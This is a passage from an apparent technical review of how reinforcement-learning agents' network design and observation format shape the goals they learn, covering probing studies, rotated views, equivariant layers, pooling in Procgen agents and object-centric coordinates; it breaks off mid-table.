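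Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. A probe given only the activations at that square did almost as well as one also given those at the neighbouring squares. The network therefore represents the agent's plan square by square.

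Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plan in 200 levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors, and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%. These edits changed the route but not the goal. *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent* notes that Sokoban does not allow redirecting an agent to a different goal.

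In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan directly from individual channels and worked out how the network builds it. Some filters start a path at each box, and others at each target. Other filters extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the paths meet. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it.

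Since these filters are the same everywhere, the method should work at positions and on boards that were not included in the agent's training. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the path-extending filters by 1.4. They found similar filters in four other networks trained from different random starting values.

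The Sokoban agent and the maze agent both record their targets on maps aligned with the picture, but only the maze agent favours a particular corner. Such maps alone therefore do not produce a goal of reaching a particular place. The difference most likely comes from the training levels, since the targets varied in Sokoban but the cheese was confined to one region in the maze. The networks also differ, so the comparison does not prove that the training levels are responsible.

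### What a probe can establish

A probe can find information that the network does not use. Taufeeque and colleagues compared their channels with earlier probes by using each to try to change the agent's action. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded in 53.2% of cases, while editing along the probe's direction succeeded in 20.7%. They explain that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

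This caution applies to attention-based networks, where most of the evidence comes from probes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to read the contents of a grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, from a language model's activations. The probes were 75% accurate before the model reasoned about its move and 60% accurate afterwards. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes identified the current subgoal from the activations of a transformer trained on grid-world behaviour. Their accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network.

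Neither result shows which coordinates the network uses. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a more direct method, which is to train one decoder to predict positions relative to a fixed origin and another to predict them relative to the agent's body. If one decoder is clearly more accurate, the network probably represents space in that frame. Only an intervention, however, can show that the network's actions depend on that frame.

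Some evidence suggests that the form of a representation affects where an agent goes. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that receives its goal as an input. The agent headed for the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. An architecture that represents two places alike could therefore cause an agent to confuse them.

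Inspecting a trained network cannot show what a different architecture would have learned from the same levels. Mini and colleagues can say that their agent uses a map of the cheese and favours one corner of the screen, but all fifteen of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks have the same design. To find out whether padding or flattening caused the preference for the corner, researchers would need to train networks without these features on the same mazes, then check whether channels like 121 still point to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

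## Changing the agent's view and building in rotation

Experimenters can change the picture the network receives while keeping the network and the training levels the same. They can also build a symmetry into the network's weights. Both methods remove some candidate goals before training starts, and one early experiment shows which ones.

### Simple Zelda

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, used a small game called Simple Zelda. The player starts in the middle of a map without walls and has to pick up a key and then reach a door. The key and the door were always to the player's left in training and always to the right in testing. The training and test sets each had 1,190 levels, which covered every possible placement on that side.

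Ye and colleagues changed the picture in three ways:

- Centring shifts the picture so that the player is always in the middle.
- Rotation turns the picture so that the player always faces up. The software turns the agent's chosen move back before passing it to the game, so "up" means "forward".
- Cropping centres the picture and shows only the player's immediate surroundings.

| Changes to the picture | Wins in training | Wins in testing |
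|---|---|---|
| None (fixed view) | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Centring | 100.0% | 3.8% |
| Centring and cropping | 100.0% | 14.9% |
| Rotation | 100.0% | 70.5% |
| Centring and rotation | 100.0% | 49.0% |
| All three | 99.9% | 62.9% |

The corridor example predicts this pattern. Centring the view rules out going to a fixed spot on the screen, but going left still wins every training level, and recordings of early agents showed that they had learned to do this. With rotation, the player starts each episode facing a random direction, so a key on the left of the map can appear above, below or on either side of the player in the turned picture, and no single direction on the screen always leads to it.

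Rotation also makes the test levels more like the training levels. The key appears straight ahead whether the player is facing left towards a key on the left or right towards a key on the right. On a map symmetrical about the player's starting point, every test level therefore has a counterpart in training, and an agent that sees only the rotated picture should win nearly all the test levels. It is unclear why the agents won only 70.5%, or why adding centring made them worse. Centring pads the picture with black, which may shrink the objects, since the network's input stays at 84 by 84 pixels. Chance may also play a part, because each row averages only three trained models.

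### Reading direction from the avatar

In the first version of the experiment, agents won almost no test levels even with all three changes. The avatar, a small drawing of the player, turned with the rest of the picture, so its angle showed which way the player was facing on the map. Ye and colleagues concluded that the agents used this angle to work out where left was.

They replaced the avatar with a plain square, which improved test results in every experiment. The table above shows results from agents trained this way. Replacing all the other objects with squares too did not improve results further. As with zero padding, a few pixels were enough for agents to learn a goal that the design seemed to rule out.

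### Harder games

The results on three harder games were mixed. In these games, agents trained on five levels and then played new ones.

| Changes to the picture | Zelda, testing | Boulder Dash, testing | Solarfox, testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed view) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Centring | 1.0% | 0.2% | 86.1% |
| Centring and cropping | 5.2% | 0.8% | 90.7% |
| Rotation | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
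| Centring and rotation | 0.9% | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| All three | 22.0% | 1.0% | 86.4% |

The full version of Zelda adds walls and moving enemies, and only the combination of all three changes helped much. Agents did poorly at Boulder Dash even in training, perhaps because the screen doesn't show how many diamonds they have collected. Centring helped in Solarfox, where the player steers a ship that never stops moving, but rotation alone cut wins in training from 87.7% to 29.5%, so those agents had failed to learn the game.

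These games provide less evidence about learned goals than Simple Zelda does. Their test levels have new layouts but do not reverse a regularity such as "the key is on the left", so a low score may reflect a lack of skill.

### A smaller, centred view

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) compared different views for the agent in a task with written instructions, such as to put a picture frame on a bed. The agents learned to lift ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there. The agents had the same design in every condition, with a flattened convolutional network and a memory.

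| View | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, agent-centred view | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room, seen from the agent's position | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The agent-centred view accounts for most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room, although the task was harder to learn with this view. With five agents per condition, the difference between the two grid views is only just statistically significant.

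The centred view also showed only 5 by 5 cells, while the fixed view showed all 9 by 9, so some of the improvement may come from cropping. In Simple Zelda, cropping a centred picture raised wins from 3.8% to 14.9%. Hill and colleagues' test also differs from moving a target, since it measures whether an agent can combine a familiar object with a familiar action.

### Views and controls

An agent-centred view may not help if the controls use a different frame. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), an agent had to fetch food only when a dominant rival could not see it. The agent saw either a fixed map or its surroundings from its own position and heading. It moved either in compass directions or forward, backward, left and right relative to its heading.

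Agents performed well in only one of the four combinations, the agent's own view with its own directions. Those agents took the food in 93% of the cases where they should have and left it alone in 99% of the others. An agent that sees food straight ahead but must choose between north, south, east and west needs to know its heading, which its own view does not show. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the moves back.

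The fixed map was better for one part of the task, judging whether the rival could see the food. When Labash and colleagues trained networks on this judgment alone, those given the fixed map exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while those given the agent's own view were at about 83% after twenty.

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) likewise found that simulated pedestrians tended to move more efficiently when their observations and controls were both relative to their heading. But these pedestrians also received their absolute position, so they could still have learned goals tied to particular places.

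The choice of coordinate frame sometimes makes little difference. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it, with ten training runs per design. Centring the coordinates on the agent rather than on the other craft had no large effect. This is unsurprising, since the agent's position relative to the other craft and the other craft's position relative to the agent differ only in sign.

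### Tying weights together

Turning the picture and then turning the moves back makes the whole agent rotation-equivariant, whatever network it contains. If the entire scene turns, including the player, the network receives the same input as before, and the agent's move turns with the scene.

Designers can also put the symmetry into the weights. Van der Pol and colleagues do this by averaging. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, and let G be the set of transformations the layer should respect. For each transformation g, the matrix L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g transforms its output. The averaged weights are

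S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g

where |G| is the number of transformations. The result always satisfies the symmetry, and weights that already satisfied it stay the same.

Suppose the only input is the coin's offset d, which is positive if the coin is on the right, and the outputs are scores for "left" and "right". Mirroring the scene reverses the sign of d and swaps the scores. An ordinary layer might compute 0.2d for "left" and 1.0d + 3 for "right". Averaging each score with the opposite score for the mirrored scene gives −0.4d + 1.5 for "left" and 0.4d + 1.5 for "right".

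| Coin | Ordinary layer: left, right | Averaged layer: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cells to the right | 0.4, **5.0** | 0.7, **2.3** |
| 2 cells to the left | −0.4, **1.0** | **2.3**, 0.7 |

The ordinary layer moves right in both cases because the constant 3 favours "right" wherever the coin is. This kind of bias lets a shift-invariant network learn "keep going right". After averaging, both scores have the same constant, so it no longer affects the choice. If the averaged layer learns to move toward coins on the right, it will also move toward coins on the left.

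### What carries over

*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) explains that building in rotation lets what the critic and policy learn about one state apply automatically to every rotated copy of it. *SWAP* (2026) applies the same idea to a parkour robot, using a mirror-equivariant actor and a mirror-invariant critic.

In *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (2020) trained two networks on the game Pacman, an ordinary one and one with convolutional layers equivariant under quarter turns and reflections. To test how well the networks performed on a rotated screen, they then rotated the screen and retrained only the last layer.

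| Screen | Ordinary network, average reward | Equivariant network, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 129 | 125 |
| Turned 90° | 49 | 99 |
| Turned 180° | 53 | 104 |
| Turned 270° | 51 | 98 |

The equivariant layers remained useful at every angle. However, the agents received some retraining, and Pacman's food is spread along all the paths of the maze, so this result concerns skills more than goals. The advantage also depends on how symmetrical the game is. In Snake, where food can appear anywhere, the equivariant network earned 30% more reward with 90% fewer parameters. On the original Pacman screen, its early lead disappeared with more training. Van der Pol and colleagues found a much smaller difference on Breakout than on Pong.

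### When the environment breaks the symmetry

These methods assume that the transformation leaves both the reward and the environment's dynamics unchanged. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reports large gains for robot arms, notes that some Atari games violate this assumption. The assumption also fails when the camera does not look straight down, because rotating the image is then not the same as rotating the objects in it.

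A mirror-equivariant policy can handle an asymmetry in the environment if the asymmetry is visible in the network's input. For example, a corridor might have a one-way door that opens only to the right. If the door has an arrow on it, mirroring the picture reverses the arrow, and a door with a reversed arrow would open to the left, so the policy can handle this door. If nothing in the picture shows the door, the policy must treat the two directions as mirror images even though one is blocked.

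Chang and colleagues tested the second situation in a grid world where fixed obstacles blocked some cells, but the network received only the coordinates of the agent and the goal. As the number of obstacles grew, the performance of strictly equivariant agents fell much faster than that of the others. The agents that Chang and colleagues designed kept performing well. Each contains an equivariant network, an ordinary network, and two models that predict the next state, one equivariant and one not. Where the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent switches to the ordinary network.

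On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, strictly equivariant agents became unstable or failed completely. On a swimming robot, whose environment is almost perfectly symmetrical, strict equivariance was among the best methods. Switching between the equivariant and ordinary networks works best when the symmetry breaks only in some places. Gravity breaks it everywhere, and Chang and colleagues concede that their method then relies mostly on the ordinary network and offers little benefit.

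A network can also receive the direction of gravity as an input. *Subequivariant Graph Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023) does this for simulated walking robots. Its network takes in the positions and velocities of the limbs, the direction of gravity and the direction of the target, and computes dot products between these vectors. Turning all the vectors together leaves the dot products unchanged, but tilting only the robot changes those that involve gravity, so the network can respond differently when the robot is not upright. Gravity always points down, so the remaining symmetry is rotation about the vertical axis, which means that a robot that has learned to walk north can also walk east.

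### Tilted holes

Even when an agent's view rotates correctly, its body may not rotate with it. In *Where Does the Symmetry Break?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had learned to insert a part into a vertical hole. They tilted the hole and expressed positions, movements and actions in a frame attached to the hole, so it was still vertical in the policy's inputs. But the arm's base stayed on the table, and gravity still pointed down.

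With the hole tilted away from the robot, success fell from 91% to 89% at 15°, 73% at 30° and 45% at 45°. Huang and colleagues then corrected four things that had not turned with the hole. They gave the policy the joint angles it would have received if the base had turned too, adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping, relaxed its joint limits, and turned the loads on its hand along with the hole. Together, these corrections raised success at 45° to 87%. The arm accounted for more than half of the loss and the loads for a quarter to a third, measured in log-odds.

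Like the avatar in Simple Zelda, the joint angles are an input that stays in the old frame after everything else has changed. Huang and colleagues also tested a policy from another insertion task, for which only the joint limits mattered. It succeeded 98% of the time with both a vertical hole and one tilted 30° sideways, while the first policy's success rate fell to 53% at that tilt. These are capability failures, because both policies were still trying to insert the part.

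### When the goal is a place or a direction

Built-in symmetry does the most harm when the designer wants the agent to go to a particular place or in a particular direction. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, measured this harm in an image task whose correct answer depended on left and right. Each example was a pair of pictures of three toy ducks, and the network had to predict by which multiple of 45° the ducks had turned from one to the other. In one version, the correct answer was the opposite angle whenever the yellow duck started to the left of the orange one.

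A rotation-invariant network cannot use that rule, because turning both pictures can swap left and right. It can still get 0° and 180° right, since these are their own opposites. For the other six angles, half of the rotated copies of any example need one answer and half need the opposite, so the network can be right at most half the time. The maximum accuracy is therefore

2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%

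An ordinary convolutional network did better than the invariant one. In other versions, which altered the pictures by, for example, tilting the camera, the built-in symmetry applied only to pictures that never occurred, and the invariant network did better, especially with few examples. In their later theory, Wang and colleagues warn that such a symmetry can also do harm, but leave open when it does. The shift symmetry in the corridor also applied only to pictures that never occurred, until the coin moved.

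Building in rotation can make a place goal harder to reach. Suppose an empty square room has a reward in the top-right corner, and the network's only input is the agent's position. If the network is equivariant under quarter turns and the agent goes straight to the top-right corner from one starting point, it must go straight to a different corner from each rotated copy of that point. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, strict equivariance amounts to learning in an averaged environment, which here has a quarter of the reward in each corner. The agent could still reach the reward by following the walls clockwise, a rule that quarter turns leave unchanged, but this often takes longer. The agent can't follow the rule "keep going right", because rotating its position must also rotate the direction it moves.

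A visible landmark or a compass would make both goals possible again. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) describes three ways to treat a special direction in a model that predicts the motion of particles under gravity. The designer can leave the direction out, supply it, or have the model learn it in training as a single vector shared by all layers. Supplying the direction would suit a designer who wants an agent with a direction goal. Having the agent learn it is riskier, because in Simple Zelda the learned vector could point left, and the agent could again win every training level without looking for the key.

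## Replacing flattening with pooling in Procgen agents

A designer can make a Procgen agent less sensitive to shifts by changing only the step after its last convolutional layer. Trumpp and colleagues replaced the Impala-CNN's flattening step with global average pooling and called the result the Impoola-CNN. They report in their preprint that the idea came from a programming mistake. While testing a method for deleting unimportant weights, they had shrunk only the layer after flattening, and the agent still played well.

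### Scores on unseen levels

Trumpp and colleagues trained both networks on all 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game. Agents trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps or on 1,000 hard levels for 100 million steps. Each evaluation on the full range of levels covered 2,500 episodes. Most agents used PPO. Others used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, without a separate actor.

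Scores run from 0, meant to represent random play, to 1 for perfect play. Trumpp and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, so a few unusually good or bad runs have little influence. On unseen easy levels, the largest pooled network scored 17% higher than the largest flattening network and had 35% fewer parameters.

The pooled network is also wider than the flattening network, with four times as many feature maps per layer as the standard design rather than three times as many. Based on their layer sizes, the pooled network has about 1.55 million convolutional parameters and the flattening network has about 0.87 million, so part of the 17% may come from the wider convolutional layers.

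The pooled network also did better when both networks had twice the standard number of maps. At that width it has 409,488 parameters, and the flattening network has 1,441,680. On easy levels, the flattening network was only slightly behind in training but fell further behind on unseen levels. On hard levels, it was behind in training too. Pooling also helped agents trained on unlimited levels and agents trained with DQN, although DQN agents scored much lower than PPO agents overall.

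### Shifting the fish

To measure how much the agents depended on position, Trumpp and colleagues made translation sensitivity maps for Bigfish, a game with a fixed view in which the player steers a fish among other fish. They took pictures from the game and moved all the fish together by up to eight pixels in each direction, while the background stayed in place. For each shift they computed

s = Σ_a |π(a | original picture) − π(a | shifted picture)|

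which is the total change in the probabilities of the 15 actions. If a shift lowers the probability of "left" from 0.7 to 0.4 and raises that of "right" from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.6. The maximum is 2, for an agent that switches entirely to different actions.

Every picture had the player near the centre and at least one other fish in view. Shifting all the fish by the same amount doesn't change their relative positions, so the best action should usually stay the same. But the flattening network's action probabilities changed substantially, while the pooled network's remained stable.

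This is good evidence that pooling reduces sensitivity to position, at least for small shifts in one game. Eight pixels correspond to only one cell of the network's final feature maps. The test also doesn't show whether the agent learned a direction goal or an object goal. An agent that always swam right and an agent that responded perfectly to the other fish would both score 0 at every shift. An experimenter could separate the two only by moving the other fish while leaving the player in place.

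### Fixed and agent-centred views

Pooling brought the largest gains in games other than CoinRun, Jumper, Ninja and Caveflyer, which keep the player at the centre of the picture. In a comparison of ten games on the easy setting, the flattening network did better only in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training.

That advantage shrank in the hard setting, where the flattening network's scores on unseen levels stopped improving early and the pooled network caught up. The preprint described the pooled network's final scores in these games as higher, but the published paper describes the two networks' scores as comparable. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that information about screen position helps the network early in training in agent-centred games but also encourages overfitting, and they see signs of this in CoinRun.

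The early advantage of flattening is expected in an agent-centred view, where the next layer can read an object's offset from the player directly. Flattening had no advantage in Caveflyer, perhaps because the player can turn in any direction, so an object at the same spot on the screen may require different actions at different times. With only four agent-centred games, other differences between the games are hard to rule out as the cause.

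### Less sensitivity or fewer weights?

Pooling also removes most of the weights in the next layer, which could improve scores even if shift invariance has no effect. To separate the two effects, Trumpp and colleagues tried other ways of shrinking the final feature maps. The table shows these variants at twice the standard width.

| Step after the last convolutional layer | Numbers passed on | Parameters in the next layer | Sensitivity to shifts in Bigfish |
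|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 4,096 | 1,048,832 | high |
| Average of each quarter of a map (2 by 2) | 256 | 65,792 | higher than with global averaging |
| Global average | 64 | 16,640 | low |
| Global maximum | 64 | 16,640 | higher than with global averaging |
| Depthwise convolution | 64 | 16,640 | high |

The depthwise convolution is the most informative variant. It reduces each feature map to one number by means of a learned filter that covers the whole map:

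m(c) = Σ_p D(c, p) F(c, p)

Here F(c, p) is the value of map c in cell p, and D(c, p) is the weight on that value. Global average pooling is the special case in which every weight is 1/64. This network could therefore have learned to average, but it remained highly sensitive to shifts and scored substantially worse than the networks with average pooling. The next layer is equally small in both designs, so its size cannot explain the difference. However, the filters start with random weights, which may have given the next layer a poor signal early in training and lowered the scores for a reason unrelated to invariance.

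The 2-by-2 average keeps some information about position, namely which quarter of the picture an object is in. It did better than flattening but worse than global averaging in fixed-view games, and it matched flattening in agent-centred games. The number of weights alone would not obviously explain why the ranking depends on the view.

In theory, a global maximum is as invariant as a global average. Its higher sensitivity may come from the strides and borders of earlier layers. A maximum depends on a single cell, so a change in that cell can change the output by the full amount, while averaging over 64 cells divides the change by 64.

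Pooling did not help the Nature-CNN, an older network with three convolutional layers. Trumpp and colleagues suspect this network was already too small, and pooling reduced it further, from 342,448 parameters to 96,688. Another possible reason is that each cell of its final maps covers only 36 of the picture's 64 pixels in each direction, which is too few to relate distant objects before pooling.

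### Evidence for the smaller layer

In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) explain the problem with flattening differently. They studied a soft mixture of experts, which replaces the layer after flattening with several small networks, the experts. This design divides the final feature maps into tokens, one for each position, and gives each expert weighted averages of them. Their agent was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and they tested it mainly on 20 Atari games. A single large expert did about as well as several, so they attribute most of the benefit to the tokens. Simply replacing flattening with global average pooling also improved scores.

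In another experiment, they rearranged the values in the feature maps in a fixed, arbitrary order before dividing them into tokens. This did worse than every other way of making tokens, although it kept the same amount of information. They conclude that preserving the maps' spatial structure is important. Such a rearrangement would not affect an ordinary layer after flattening, beyond chance variation, because that layer has a separate weight for every value and treats no two values as neighbours. An expert applies the same weights to every token, which makes sense only if each token describes one position in the same way. The result therefore suggests that the benefit comes from sharing weights across positions, as pooling does, rather than merely from having fewer weights.

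Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put more emphasis on the size of the connection between the convolutional layers and the next layer. Widening only the next layer harmed Rainbow about as much as widening the whole network to the same number of parameters. Removing 90% of the weights from this layer alone worked better than removing 90% throughout the network. The remaining weights are still position-specific, so this method helps without making the network shift-invariant. But global average pooling did better than weight removal and the other methods they compared, and it also helped widened Rainbow networks on Procgen.

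Removing weights did not help Trumpp and colleagues' PPO agents on Procgen. A soft mixture of ten experts helped noticeably, but less than pooling. Trumpp and colleagues think weight removal may have failed because it was developed for agents like DQN, and because their agents trained for only 25 million steps, while the Atari agents trained for 200 million.

Pooling may also help the rest of the network to train. Researchers often measure how well a network trains by its share of dormant neurons, whose output stays close to zero. In Trumpp and colleagues' agents, the share in the layer after flattening or pooling ended up about the same in both designs. In the second convolutional layer, it rose during training with flattening and fell with pooling. In Sokar and Castro's widened Rainbow networks, by contrast, many neurons were dormant in the layer after flattening and few in the convolutional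 layers. Dormant neurons may be a symptom of poor training in both cases, but they aren't evidence of a single cause.

Lower sensitivity to position probably explains part of the improvement on Procgen, since the depthwise convolution failed and the gains depended on the view. A smaller layer also seems to help. No experiment isolates either factor, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

### Sharper pictures and other encoders

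*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to sharper images. It rendered the 16 games at sizes from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, showing the same part of the level each time. At 112 pixels, each final feature map has 196 cells instead of 64, so the layer after flattening has about three times as many weights, while the layer after pooling stays the same size.

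On easy levels, the pooled network's score on unseen levels rose with resolution and reached 0.674 at 112 pixels. The flattening network peaked at 0.527 at 80 pixels and then declined, so the pooled network's best score was 28% higher. On hard levels, higher resolution helped both networks. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot. Scores in CoinRun and Jumper improved little, but in Ninja, higher resolution helped the pooled network catch up with the flattening one.

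The 2026 study also strengthens the case for the smaller layer. Trumpp and colleagues kept flattening but reduced the next layer from 256 units to 50. At both resolutions they tested, scores fell on training levels and rose on unseen levels. This network still has separate weights for each position, so a narrower layer can reduce overfitting without shift invariance. Adding a fourth convolutional block, which shrinks the final maps, helped more. Global average pooling still gave the best scores overall.

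Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025), in *Hadamax Encoding*, argue against averaging because it blurs the most important features just before the agent needs them. Their network takes the maximum over small windows and then flattens the result. It also multiplies the outputs of parallel layers and uses a different activation function. Together, the changes improved the performance of a recent DQN variant by 80% across 57 Atari games. A flattening network can therefore improve greatly without global pooling, at least on Atari. But Atari agents train and play on the same games, so memorizing positions hurts them less than it would on new Procgen levels.

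Attention is another alternative to flattening. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) compares how well an ordinary convolutional policy and several attention policies generalize to unseen tasks on Procgen. All of them use the same convolutional layers and PPO settings. One policy adds attention with two-dimensional positional encodings. The proposed design also switches off individual attention weights to reduce the amount of irrelevant information that reaches the policy.

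### What the scores leave open

High scores on unseen levels do not show which goal an agent has learned, because the coin in CoinRun is still in its usual place. Suppose an agent ignores the coin and reaches the end of the level 95% of the time. It earns 9.5 out of 10 on average, and since the usual scale for CoinRun puts 0 at a reward of 5, its score is

(9.5 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.9

An agent that seeks the coin and is equally good at avoiding obstacles gets the same score. The flattening network's early advantage in CoinRun may mean only that it learned to jump over saws sooner.

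Scores in the standard Maze game have a similar limitation. The cheese moves around in training too, so these scores don't show whether a pooled network trained with the cheese always in the corner would learn to seek the cheese.

Pooling alone may not make a CoinRun agent seek the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied PPO agents in CoinRun that could ask a supervisor for help. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Pooling can pass on only what the feature maps contain, so it would help only if it also led the convolutional layers to detect the coin.

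A search found no study that trained agents with pooled, attention-based or other encoders with the coin in its usual place and then moved the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese after training, but compared training methods and training levels rather than encoders.

Such a study would also have to specify how the agents choose actions. A PPO agent assigns a probability to each action, and it can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared the two rules on the same networks, which had been trained for only 8 million steps. In CoinRun, the agents averaged 5.72 on unseen levels when they sampled and 3.57 when they took the most likely action. A policy that chose all its actions at random averaged 3.28, so even random play reached the coin in about a third of the levels.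 An agent that samples its actions could also reach a moved coin by chance. A fair comparison of encoders would therefore need the same rule for every agent and the score of a random policy on the levels with the moved coin.

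## Giving agents objects instead of pixels

An agent that learns from pixels has to find the coin in the picture before seeking it. Designers can do this step for the agent with an object detector, a program that lists the type, position and velocity of each object on the screen. Researchers call an agent that works from such a list object-centric. In the ten-cell corridor, its only input might be a list with an agent in cell 6 and a coin in cell 3.

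The list of objects an agent receives limits which objects it can pursue. If the list leaves out the end wall, the agent cannot learn "go to the end wall". It can still learn other wrong goals, such as "go to cell 10" if it receives absolute positions, or "keep going right", which requires no objects. The agent can also ignore the coin, even if the list always includes it.

Two kinds of network commonly process these lists. A multilayer perceptron, the simpler kind, joins the entries into one long row of numbers and has separate weights for each number, like the layer after flattening. A transformer treats each object as a token and applies the same weights to every object.

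### Positions relative to an anchor

Most object-centric agents receive absolute positions, measured from a fixed point such as the top-left corner of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measured them from one of the objects instead, which they call the anchor. In Atari games this is usually the object that the player controls. If object i has position p_i and velocity v_i, and the anchor has position p_a and velocity v_a, the network receives the object's type and the differences

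p_i − p_a and v_i − v_a

The anchor stays in the list, with zeros for its position and velocity. Derstroff and colleagues call these coordinates ORCA and the transformer that uses them ORBiT.

The main example is Asterix, a game in which the player moves along horizontal platforms and collects things such as cauldrons. The positions below give the row first, then the column.

| Player | Cauldron | Cauldron relative to player |
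|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (0, 5) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 9) | (0, 5) |

In both situations the cauldron is five columns to the player's right, and the player should go right. A network given absolute coordinates receives different numbers in the two cases and has to learn the response for each platform, while a network given relative coordinates has to learn it only once.

Shifting the whole scene by b adds b to every position, and the shift cancels:

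(p_i + b) − (p_a + b) = p_i − p_a

A fixed shift doesn't affect velocities, so the whole list stays the same. Any policy that takes the list as input must therefore act as it did before, whatever its network architecture.

If the anchor has a heading, the coordinates can turn with it, as in the rotated pictures of Simple Zelda. The network then receives R(p_i − p_a), where R is the rotation that undoes the anchor's heading. Suppose someone rotates the whole scene by G. The differences become G(p_i − p_a), but the anchor has turned too, so R becomes RG⁻¹, and the two rotations cancel:

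RG⁻¹ G(p_i − p_a) = R(p_i − p_a)

The objects in the Atari experiments have no heading, so those experiments test only shifts.

Relative coordinates exclude place goals only if nothing in the list marks a place. Derstroff and colleagues note that their method discards the anchor's absolute position, but that most of their environments contain static objects that can serve as landmarks. If a static object lies at p_L, the list contains p_L − p_a, which reveals exactly where the player is. An agent can use this object to learn a place goal, just as it can use the corridor's visible end wall.

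### Thirteen Atari games

Derstroff and colleagues trained a transformer and a simple network on 13 Atari games, giving some agents absolute coordinates and others relative coordinates. They also trained a convolutional network on pixels. All the agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, with five runs per game.

To combine the games, they converted each score to a scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is human play:

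(agent − random) / (human − random)

On this scale, a few games can dominate the average. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5, so the relative transformer's average of 330 converts to about 11.4. Derstroff and colleagues therefore averaged only the middle half of the results.

| Network | Absolute coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
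| Simple network | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Both networks scored below the pixel agent's 0.69 with absolute coordinates and above it with relative ones. Even the exact position of every object was of limited use to the networks unless the input already gave positions as differences.

Derstroff and colleagues suggest that a transformer gains more from relative coordinates than a simple network does because it can process each object's relation to the anchor separately and then combine them. They add that a few games account for most of the difference between the two gains. In Asterix, switching to relative coordinates raised the transformer's average score from about 10,800 to 213,500, but the simple network's only from 1,226 to 1,265. In Boxing, the transformer averaged −11 with absolute coordinates and 90 with relative ones, but the simple network reached 93 with absolute coordinates. Part of the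 transformer's gain therefore comes from correcting a failure that the simple network didn't have.

The pixel agent also did better in individual games than the combined score suggests. It averaged higher than the relative transformer in eight of the thirteen, including Ms. Pac-Man (3,907 against 2,449) and Space Invaders (735 against 513), though several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In Pong, relative coordinates lowered the transformer's average from 18 to 13. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that Pong is harder without absolute positions, but the simple network scored 18 with either kind of coordinates.

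### Shifted scenes and reordered lists

Derstroff and colleagues then changed the games without retraining the agents. First they shifted the scene within the empty border of the screen, and for the object-centric agents they added the same offset to every position. Next they shuffled the objects in the list. Finally they used HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games, to change one feature of each game, such as stopping the cars in Freeway. They tested the shifts and the HackAtari changes on ten games each. The table shows how much of their original performance the agents lost.

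| Agent | Shifted scene | Shuffled list | Modified game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
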